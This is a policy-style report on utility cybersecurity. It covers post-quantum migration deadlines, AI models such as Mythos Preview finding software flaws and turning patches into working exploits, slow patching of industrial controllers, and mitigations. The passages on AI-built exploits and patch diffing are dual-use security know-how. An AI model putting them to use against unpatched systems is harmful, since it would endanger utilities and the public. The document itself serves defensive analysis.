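Spies can decrypt recorded traffic years later, but a forger has to be able to produce a signature while some device still accepts it. If B is the year in which attackers become able to break a method, the two risks look like this:

recorded traffic is at risk if B < year of recording + years its contents stay useful

a device is at risk of forged updates if B < year in which it stops accepting the old signatures

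With an invented break in 2035, the consequences vary a great deal:

| Example | Matters until | Effect of a break in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump command recorded in 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Password recorded in 2027 and changed every year | 2028 | None |
| Network plan recorded in 2027, accurate for 15 years | 2042 | Useful to an attacker for 7 years |
| Controller bought in 2027 with an elliptic-curve key fixed in its hardware, used for 20 years | 2047 | Open to forged updates for 12 years |
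| The same controller with a replaceable key, changed in 2031 | 2031 | None |

In this example, the purchase matters more than the recording, because a utility that buys the wrong controller next year could face the risk until the 2040s. If the reports about P-256 are right, a few laboratories may not have to wait until 2035.

### The deadlines for replacing old methods

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, gives agencies until the end of 2030 to change how the US government's most important civilian systems agree on secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, gives the remaining federal systems until 2035. Otto reports that national security systems follow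 separate NSA rules with an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027.

Britain's NCSC wants organisations to have a plan for migrating to post-quantum cryptography by 2028, carry out the most important upgrades between then and 2031, and finish by 2035. In December 2026 it repeated that the highest-priority work should be done by 1 January 2031, which in practice means the end of 2030 (KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*).

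| Systems | Change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Most important US civilian government systems | Agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Most important US civilian government systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
| Other US civilian government systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| British priority systems | Highest-priority upgrades | 1 January 2031 |
| All British systems | Full migration | 2035 |

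The US order offers privately and locally owned utilities help with their plans but sets them no deadline. The British dates are guidance, though the NCSC addresses them explicitly to operators of industrial control systems. The US order also calls for a rule requiring federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. The rule may help a small water plant more than any advice, because manufacturers that sell to the government would have a reason to build the new methods into all their products.

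Replacing encryption before signatures, as the American plan does, makes sense for a ministry with secrets to protect, because spies can record traffic sent with the old encryption and decrypt it later. At a power station, the signatures on updates should come first, and some governments treat them as more urgent. According to a list of national policies from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, the Czech cybersecurity agency wants most encryption replaced by 2030 or soon after, but wants the signing of firmware and software changed as soon as possible. The NSA, in its December advisory, also tells operators of national security systems to give priority to firmware signatures.

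The transition to post-quantum cryptography looks slow so far. Shachar Hirshberg, who runs the security company Artemis, said that 95 percent of the certificates it sees at its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and that none are post-quantum (gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Artemis's customers may not be typical of utilities, but water plants are probably not ahead of them.

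### New software or new hardware?

Ordinary computers, such as office machines, control-room servers and remote-access gateways, are the easiest to upgrade because they can mostly switch to post-quantum methods through software updates. The gateways are the obvious place to start because attackers can reach them from the internet.

Many controllers are harder to move to post-quantum cryptography. Some have the manufacturer's public key fixed in a chip, so no update can replace it. Others lack the memory or processing power, and the NCSC has warned that some infrastructure control systems couldn't run the new software (The Record's *UK agency warns post-quantum cryptography migration will be ‘very complicated’*). Keenan Skelly, who runs the company Divergent Labs, told gHale about devices with factory-set cryptography: "You replace it, and that takes budget most organizations haven't planned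 for." Vought requires federal agencies to identify systems that can't support the new methods and prioritize them for replacement or retirement.

Post-quantum signatures are large, which is a problem mainly for frequent messages. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Over an old radio link that carries 9,600 bits a second, it would take two seconds to send instead of about a twentieth of a second, which is too slow for a stream of commands. But it would add only 0.02 percent to a 10-megabyte software update. The largest hash-based signatures in NIST's standard, at nearly 50,000 bytes, would add about 0.5 percent, so operators can use the most conservative method for software updates, where signatures matter most.

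Everyday commands can carry authentication tags made with a shared key, which a quantum computer would weaken only modestly. Vought advises federal agencies to avoid protocols based on shared keys. Distributing such keys safely among thousands of office users would be hard, but it is easier in a substation, which has far fewer devices and seldom changes them.

### Being able to switch again

When an encryption method fails, it is easier to replace if the system was designed for cryptographic agility, which NIST (2025) describes as the ability to change algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping them secure and running. An engineer should be able to choose the algorithm in a settings file instead of waiting for the manufacturer to rewrite the program. The device also needs spare memory and processing power, because future algorithms may need more than today's.

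Suppose a water utility wants to change how it signs software updates. It first lists every device that checks the signatures and finds out which methods each one supports. It then installs the new method alongside the old one, tests it at one site and extends it to the rest. The last step is to disable the old method, which is easy to postpone because everything already works. Until then, the devices accept both kinds of signature, so an attacker who can forge the old kind can still get a malicious update accepted.

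During the changeover, a device can instead require two valid signatures, one of each kind. Vought accepts such hybrids but warns that they add complexity and use a lot of resources. They may not fit on a controller with little spare memory.

The timing of a switch to a new signature method matters most for devices in the field. A device normally receives the new method through an update, which it checks with the old one. While the old signatures are trustworthy, the utility can update hundreds of sites from one office. Once attackers can forge those signatures, they can send their own update first, and the device cannot distinguish it from a genuine one. The utility would then have to send a technician to every site.

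## Does faster discovery of software flaws favour attackers or defenders?

In the long run, faster discovery probably favours defenders, at least for software that somebody still maintains. For the next year or two it may well favour attackers, because AI now finds flaws and turns them into exploits much faster than people can fix them. By November 2026, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had found with its models and reported to them.

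### From discovery to fix

Suppose a water plant's remote-maintenance program copies a user's name into a space for 32 characters without checking how long the name is. A longer name overwrites whatever the computer has stored next to that space, and a carefully chosen one might let an outsider run commands. The mistake can go unnoticed for 15 years because the users' real names all fit and the program works normally.

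When a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw, she confirms that it is real and reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. They write, test and release a patch. An entry then appears in a public catalogue, usually under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The plant may then install the patch.

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw to the software's maintainers before making it public. By convention, they publish it 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch is ready sooner, about 45 days after the patch comes out (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The deadline gives maintainers time to fix the flaw but keeps them from ignoring the report indefinitely. An attacker who finds the flaw first keeps it secret as a zero-day.

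| Step | Who does it | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, software makers or attackers | Much faster and cheaper |
| Confirming it | Researchers and maintainers | Faster, because a model can build a test that triggers the flaw |
| Writing the patch | Maintainers | AI can draft a fix, but people still review it |
| Publishing the flaw | Maintainers and catalogue staff | Far more to process |
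| Working out an exploit from the patch | Attackers | Hours instead of weeks |
| Installing the patch | Users | Little |

### What the searches of 2026 found

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In roughly the first month of this programme, Project Glasswing, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

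Firefox is the best-documented case. Its maker, Mozilla, reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that version 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla ran many copies of the model in parallel, each on one file of source code. Mozilla in effect told each copy that the code contained a flaw and asked it to find the flaw and build a test for it. Running the test showed whether the flaw was real. Mozilla's earlier experiments, with models that only read the code, had produced too many false alarms to be practical. The new method found a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one.

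A single flaw may not be enough for an attack, even if it has a high rating. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the computer. Mozilla's logs also show that the model repeatedly tried one way out of the compartment and failed, because engineers had already redesigned that part of the browser to block the whole approach.

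Anthropic has also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. One flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. It was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Anthropic (2026) lists another flaw as high severity. It was in open62541, a program that industrial equipment uses to exchange data.

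The company publishes a running count of these open-source findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how it stood in May.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

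The share has doubled but is still low. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, most of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many of the reports turned out to be duplicates, which the company stopped counting in November.

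Outside reviewers had confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they checked, so most of the flaws seem to be real, but their severity is more doubtful. In the late summer, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared severity ratings for the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). He also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421.

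The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of many findings before it can reveal them. Outsiders can later use a hash to check that nobody has altered the description, but not to judge whether the flaw was serious.

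### Better at finding flaws, or just better funded?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

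It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The comparison with the previous model, which had found only 22 flaws in Firefox, is also inconclusive because Mozilla had improved its own search system in the meantime.

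Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest a modest gain. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, which was of low severity. The security company AISLE reports that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw in code already picked out for inspection is much easier than finding it in a million lines.

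*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, takes the opposite view, that discovery is Mythos Preview's most significant advance. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. Epoch AI thinks the model raises fewer false alarms than older models and judges severity better, and either improvement would let a maintainer get through more real flaws in a day. But Palo Alto Networks, a security company, at first found that about 30 percent of the reports from Mythos Preview and two other new models were false, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

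If Epoch AI is right, the new models favour attackers at first, because the skill that clearly improved is writing working exploits. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender can fix a flaw without one, as Mozilla generally does.

Google has done similar work. In autumn 2024, its Big Sleep agent found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it the same day. In July 2025, Google said the agent had helped it find another SQLite flaw, one that only attackers knew about and were likely to use soon. Google DeepMind also built CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, which contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. That is far fewer than Anthropic's 5,087 reports, but fixing flaws takes longer than finding them.

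OpenAI introduced its own flaw-finding agent, Aardvark, in October 2025. It found 92 percent of the known or planted flaws in test code. Nobody can calculate such a percentage for real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. OpenAI has since started Daybreak, a programme that Epoch AI counts as an investment in finding flaws, in addition to Glasswing.

### Are flaws few or many?

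Fixing a flaw does more to protect a program that has few others, because defenders can find and fix them all. If a program has thousands, an attacker who loses one can easily find another.

Suppose a program has N exploitable flaws. Defenders find and fix D of them, and an attacker finds A, with both sides searching at random. On average, the attacker still has:

A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws

For an attacker who has found ten:

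| Flaws in the program (N) | Fixed by defenders (D) | Share fixed | Attacker's flaws that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| 200 | 190 | 95% | 0.5 |

A hundred fixes barely reduce the attacker's supply of flaws in the first row but halve it in the third. Before AI, most software was probably close to the first row, because skilled people had time to examine only a small part of it. An AI that can read all of it could move defenders towards the lower rows, even if flaws are plentiful.

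In the last row, an average of only half a flaw still works, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one may be all the attacker needs. If 99 percent were fixed instead of 95 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent.

Real searches aren't random either. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so each fix is more likely to remove one the attacker has found. An attacker who knows this may search where the defenders' tools are weak.

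The evidence on how many flaws exist is mixed. The curl result suggests that a carefully maintained program can have few flaws left that current models can find. But Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month during 2025, and said in May that more flaws remained. Most software has received far less scrutiny than either program.

### An attack that needs three secret flaws

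*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), measured how long software flaws stay secret, using records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection.

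Suppose an attack on a power company needs three secret flaws, perhaps one to get into the office network, one to cross into the plant network and one to take over a controller. The attack fails if the company learns of any of these flaws and fixes it. If each flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered within a year, the chance that all three stay secret for that year is 0.943³, or 84 percent. If AI raises the yearly rate to 50 percent, the chance falls to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent.

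The 5.7 percent figure may be too low even for the period before AI. At a constant rate of loss, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13 percent of flaws a year, which would give the three-flaw attack a 65 percent chance of still working after a year. The study's rediscovery rate also varies with the period chosen, from under 1 percent over 90 days to 40 percent over all 14 years.

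| Yearly chance of losing each flaw | All three work after two weeks | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (yearly rediscovery in the RAND study) | 99% | 92% | 84% |
| 13% (from the average life of 6.9 years) | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| 50% (invented, with AI) | 92% | 35% | 12.5% |

A high rate of rediscovery is bad for an attacker who stockpiles flaws, as a government might when preparing for a possible war. If 50 percent of flaws were rediscovered each year, the attacker would need four different flaws for each of the three steps to get back to roughly the old odds, and would lose about half of the twelve every year. Stockpiling was already expensive. In a separate study, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how long flaws last.

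An attacker who can find new flaws on demand is much less likely to lose them before an attack. If an AI finds all three flaws two weeks beforehand, they have a 92 percent chance of still working, even at the high rate. This attacker needs a good model and software that still has flaws to find, but doesn't need a stockpile.

Attacks on infrastructure are harder to do this way. An attacker who has to spend six months testing an exploit on a copy of the plant's equipment needs the flaws to stay secret for that long, which at the high rate happens only about a third of the time. Finding flaws on demand therefore helps an attacker more with opening breakers once than with destroying machines in a planned way.

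The 50 percent rate is an assumption, but rediscovery appears to be becoming common. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, about one for every eleven flaws the ledger listed as fixed. VulnCheck reports that AISLE also found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases come from popular open-source code that several companies were searching at once, so they probably overstate the rate of rediscovery for an obscure industrial controller.

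Rediscovery helps a defender only if the finder reports the flaw. A rival government that found the same flaw would keep quiet, so the RAND figures could not include its discovery. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly objects that the RAND study measured how often zero-days become public, which isn't quite the main concern of opponents of government stockpiles. It also warns that the study's collection of flaws was small and possibly unusual.

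Ablon and Bogart give both sides of the argument over those stockpiles. A government that reports a flaw other people are unlikely to find gives up a useful weapon and protects the public only a little, but if others often find the same flaws, keeping them secret leaves its own citizens exposed to attack. If the chance of someone else finding a flaw were 50 percent a year, a government that kept one secret for a year would have an even chance that somebody else had found it too, so AI strengthens the case for reporting flaws promptly.

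### The patch gives the flaw away

When a maintainer publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one. In the water plant's remote-maintenance program, the patch would add a line that rejects names longer than 32 characters, so an attacker would know to try a longer name. Every computer without the patch is then open to a flaw that was secret the day before. Security specialists call these flaws N-days, where N is the number of days since publication.

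Working backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes used to take scarce expertise. WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The exploit writers in the RAND study needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit once they had found a suitable flaw.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far AI has shortened the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's models 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages, but no internet access and no description of the flaws. One model, Mythos Preview, worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. It finished the first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

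Mozilla publishes changes to its source code before it ships the update that contains them. For the patches in the test, the median gap was 19 days, so an attacker could have had an exploit more than two weeks before most users could install the fix. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the model had to work from the finished program. From 21 patches, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. Anthropic's best public model at the time came close but produced none.

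Both tests left out parts of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against one component, without the compartments that protect the rest of the computer, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But as Xiao and colleagues say, writing the exploit was the step that depended most on rare experts.

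The change does most harm to people who used to patch fairly quickly. Suppose an exploit appears either 22 days after a patch or one day after it:

| User installs the patch after | Days exposed, exploit after 22 days | Days exposed, exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0 | 10 |
| 30 days | 8 | 29 |
| 90 days | 68 | 89 |

Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses forces computers to restart after eleven days, which was usually soon enough under the old conditions. A user who waits 90 days to update was already exposed for most of that time. For that user, the bigger change is that more people can attack, since an exploit that once took an expert a month now costs about as much as a used car.

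### Maintainers and catalogues under strain

Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer working on one flaw at a time could patch six within the 90-day limit. By November, Anthropic had sent 680 projects an average of seven or eight reports each, and it was one of several companies sending them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

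Software maintainers were already tired before the discovery of flaws sped up. Mozilla describes how anyone could easily get an AI to produce a convincing report of a flaw that didn't exist, which a maintainer then had to spend hours disproving. Better models produce fewer false reports, but a true report requires more work than a false one because somebody has to write, review and test a patch.

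Slowing down also carries risks. By November, outside reviewers had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers by that route, although some were duplicates or flaws that nobody would bother to fix. Attackers may independently find the real flaws during the delay, and a large private list of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

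Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by the same date. The companies could assign paid staff and didn't have to coordinate with outsiders. Mozilla still needed more than 100 people to write and review its fixes, and few projects have even ten people.

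The public catalogues of software flaws have a similar problem. They gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. NIST, which runs the US database that adds severity scores and lists of affected products, fell so far behind in 2024 that thousands of entries went without them. A missing score can lead a small utility's only IT worker to choose the wrong one of 20 updates to install first. In April 2025, the US government's contract for running the CVE programme came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.

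The catalogues are also becoming a poor measure of how many flaws there are. Mozilla grouped 316 flaws it had found internally, by AI and other methods, under three CVE numbers in Firefox 150. Epoch AI's count of published flaws excludes flaws that companies have found but not yet disclosed, so discoveries may have risen much more than the catalogues show.

Busy defenders have coped by fixing only the flaws that attackers are likely to use. In 2025, CISA added only about 240 flaws to its list of those known to be under attack. Fixing only the likely targets works less well if AI can exploit flaws that people would have left alone. In the Windows test, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to attract a working exploit. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in the least likely group.

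### The long run and the next few years

Mozilla makes the most confident case for defenders. Attackers used to have an advantage because automated tools missed many flaws that a skilled person could find, and an attacker could spend months looking for just one. Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, so defenders can now search for all of them cheaply. It also hasn't seen the model find anything that a top human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find every one.

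The argument that faster discovery favours defenders is stronger when developers search new code before they release it. If they remove a flaw before release, attackers have no patch to study and users have none to install. Languages such as Rust, which rule out whole classes of memory errors, would help in the same way. But most of the flaws found in 2026 were in software that people were already using, so each fix also showed attackers a flaw they could use against anyone who had not installed it.

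Sceptics can reply that the supply of flaws isn't fixed. AI is writing more code, and Mozilla itself warns that programs could become too complex for people to understand, with flaws multiplying as fast as AI finds them. Better models may also keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. The best test would be to run several new models on Firefox with the same budget. If each found fewer serious flaws than the one before, Mozilla's optimism would look justified.

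Even if Mozilla is right about the 2030s, utilities could still be at risk over the next few years. Anthropic accepts that the period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly "presents new risks", and in May it expected other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leaders implied that one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though such a large jump may take longer to match. By November, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the reported open-source flaws.

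Optimists reply that a head start is better than none, because attackers with their own models would have found the flaws anyway. The release of GPT-5.5 did not bring the wave of destruction that some people had feared, although its skills were close to those of an early version of Mythos Preview. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks in November, but none of them exploited new weaknesses. So far, attackers seem to have gained more from known flaws that people had not fixed than from secret ones.

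That is a reason to put more effort into patching, and Anthropic says it is shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. But some products will never get a patch, because the maker has gone out of business or no longer supports them. Ablon and Bogart call the flaws in such products "immortal". If an AI finds one in an old pump controller, the owner can only disconnect the controller, put a safeguard in front of it or replace it, while an attacker can use the flaw for as long as the controller stays in service.

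## How quickly do fixes reach power and water systems?

Fixes usually take weeks or months to reach industrial equipment, and some controllers have gone more than seven years without a critical fix. Many plants can install updates only when they shut down for maintenance, so releasing patches faster may not make those plants safer. But nobody has shown that the water attacks of July 2026 depended on a missing patch. A firewall and a password would probably have protected those utilities better than learning about software flaws sooner.

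### Why plants patch slowly

A plant that runs day and night usually has to wait for a maintenance shutdown to install an update, and shutdowns may be months or a year apart. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) adds that the people responsible for operations, safety and maintenance, and often quality and compliance, must all agree before anyone touches the equipment. Testing takes more time, and the supplier may also have to approve the update.

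Solsona Zea and colleagues, who work for the industrial security company infraone, say that plant owners are tied to a supplier's firmware for 15 to 30 years. Owners can't read the code to fix a flaw themselves, and they can't easily switch products if the supplier is slow to fix it.

Controllers often stay in service after they stop getting patches, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). The FBI and EPA warn that attackers routinely target such equipment. They advise utilities to keep a list of devices that will lose support in the next 12 months, and to isolate any they can't replace in time. Even supported devices don't always get a fix. Dragos found that 26 percent of the security notices it reviewed in 2025 contained neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk.

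Small operators have the fewest people to handle updates. About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*). Many lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security. Such a utility may miss an update simply because nobody had time to read the notice.

### How long do the delays last?

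Surveys disagree on how often companies patch their operational technology (OT). Kaspersky (2025) and the research firm VDC surveyed more than 250 decision-makers in energy, utilities, manufacturing and transport. About 31 percent said they patched monthly, 47 percent every few months and 12 percent once or twice a year. The results looked worse in a 2024 survey of 150 executives by another security company, TXOne. It found that 85 percent of organisations didn't patch regularly and that most installed patches quarterly or less often, according to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*.

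Both companies sell industrial security, and an executive may not know what happens on the plant floor. "We patch monthly" could also mean that the control-room computers get monthly updates while the controllers get none.

Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, avoided this problem by looking at the devices themselves. Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, they found 68,243 publicly accessible OT devices. Some models report their firmware version to anyone who queries them, so the researchers could check it against lists of known flaws.

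About 1,200 of the devices were MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on them. The flaw had been public for more than seven years, since January 2018. The MicroLogix 1400 is also one of the two models that attackers locked in July 2026. Siemens controllers were more up to date, but about half of those the researchers found still lacked patches.

The owners weren't always to blame. Rockwell, which makes the MicroLogix, was still offering downloads of firmware with a different flaw from July 2021, and Rodda and Mavroudis could find no warning about it.

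Seven years is probably not typical, because someone who leaves a controller on the open internet is likely to be careless about updates too. Some of the devices may also have been decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. For a reasonably well-run plant, a delay of a few months is a better guess.

### Why a faster patch may not help

Suppose someone publishes a flaw in a plant's controllers on day 0. An attacker has a working exploit on day 1, the maker releases a patch on day 14, and the plant's next maintenance shutdown is on day 180. The exposure is:

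days exposed = day the plant is protected − day an exploit exists = 180 − 1 = 179

If the maker had released the patch on day 1, the plant would still have been exposed for 179 days, because nobody could have installed it before the shutdown.

| What happens | Exploit exists | Plant protected | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | Day 1 | Day 180 | 179 |
| The patch comes out on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 180 | 179 |
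| The exploit takes 24 days | Day 24 | Day 180 | 156 |
| The patch comes out on day 160, needs 30 days of testing and misses the shutdown | Day 1 | Day 545, a year later | 544 |
| A firewall rule blocks the attack from day 3 | Day 1 | Day 3 | 2 |

The 24 days in the third row are the median time from disclosure to a public exploit in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Cutting that to one day lengthens this plant's exposure from 156 days to 179, so faster exploits make its position only somewhat worse. Patch speed matters mainly when the shutdown is close, as in the fourth row, where a late patch delays installation by a whole year.

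Faster discovery has a larger effect by increasing the number of known flaws. A plant that installs fixes only during a yearly shutdown waits six months on average to fix a newly published flaw. If 20 serious flaws in its equipment are published each year, about ten are unfixed at any time (20 × 0.5). If AI triples the number to 60, about 30 are unfixed. To get back to ten, the plant would have to shut down every four months, which few owners would accept.

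Most of those flaws may never matter. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the company's review of 2025, reports that only 3 percent of industrial flaws needed immediate action. Another 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27 percent weren't worth fixing. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, of which only 29 had confirmed exploits in real use.

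This is a good argument for fixing a few flaws quickly and leaving the rest until the shutdown. However, the confirmed cases are a minimum, because many plants don't monitor their controllers closely enough to notice an exploit. If AI makes exploits easy to develop, plants will have to act quickly on more than 3 percent of flaws.

### Break-ins that need no flaw

In July 2026 most of the targeted water controllers were wired directly to a cellular modem, which put them on the public internet. Many had no firewall or gateway, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). The FBI and EPA describe attackers "turning on and setting passwords", so at least some controllers had no password before the attacks.

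Installing the 2018 patch on such a controller would have made little difference, because the attackers changed its password and network address, which are ordinary settings that an engineer can change. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* (2026) mentions a flaw from 2021 that the US government has linked to earlier attacks on controllers, but nobody has confirmed that the Minnesota attackers used it. The federal investigation is not complete, and a software flaw could still turn out to have played a part at some sites.

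Rodda and Mavroudis describe an even simpler attack in Ukraine in 2024. A program called FrostyGoop turned off the heating in apartment buildings by sending commands in Modbus, a protocol that doesn't check who sent them. Modbus was designed to work this way, so the missing check isn't a programming mistake that a patch can correct.

For an operator in this position, the disclosure of new flaws hardly matters. An AI could find many new flaws in the MicroLogix, but they would give an attacker little beyond what an open connection and a missing password already provide. Disclosure matters more to operators who have secured their connections and set passwords, because an attacker then needs another way in.

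AI can still increase the risk to owners of unprotected equipment. The AI-written scripts that US agencies warned about in August look like legitimate monitoring tools, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), so staff could easily overlook them.

### What works without a patch?

Manufacturers give plants little advice on managing without a patch. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) reviewed nearly 1,400 flaws from CISA's list of those that attackers have used. It estimated that 65 percent could be present in an industrial plant, mostly in ordinary software such as Windows, browsers and firewalls. Only 13.4 percent of all the flaws came with specific instructions for reducing the risk without a patch.

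The team then worked out its own protective measures for 198 of the flaws. Network segmentation came up most often, and the researchers rated it highly effective in more than half of those cases. These ratings are their expectations, as they didn't test the measures by attacking a protected network.

#### Taking controllers off the internet

No trial is needed to show that disconnecting controllers from the internet would have blocked the method used in July, because the attackers came in over the internet. EPA says such improvements often depend more on changing procedures than on buying expensive equipment, so small utilities can make them too.

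Finding the connection can be the hard part. CISA warned that contractors or staff may have installed unrecorded modems that routine scans miss. It found that the attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes, and told even those with mature security to check for such modems. A utility that buys remote support should therefore ask its contractors what they have installed at every site.

Some controllers also have a physical key switch, which a remote attacker can't turn. In the "run" position, it blocks changes to the control program, settings and firmware. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving the switch there except during updates. Staff should check the program first, because the switch would also block changes to a malicious program that was already installed.

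#### Restricting remote access

Most utilities still need some remote access, since an engineer can't drive to a pumping station for every alarm. The usual advice is to send all connections through one gateway that requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Solsona Zea and colleagues also want each session to be approved by a person, limited in time and recorded.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the training organisation SANS. Half of those whose organisations had suffered an incident in the past year reported unauthorised access from outside. Yet no more than 13 percent of all respondents had fully introduced session recording or live approval, and 31 percent had no formal central list of their remote connections. These figures show a weakness in remote access, but they don't measure how many attacks a gateway prevents.

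A gateway is software too, and attackers often exploit flaws in gateways and firewalls. But a utility can restart a gateway at night while the pumps keep running, so it can install a patch within days. In the earlier example, an outside attacker would have a few days to get through the gateway, even though the controller behind it stayed unpatched for six months.

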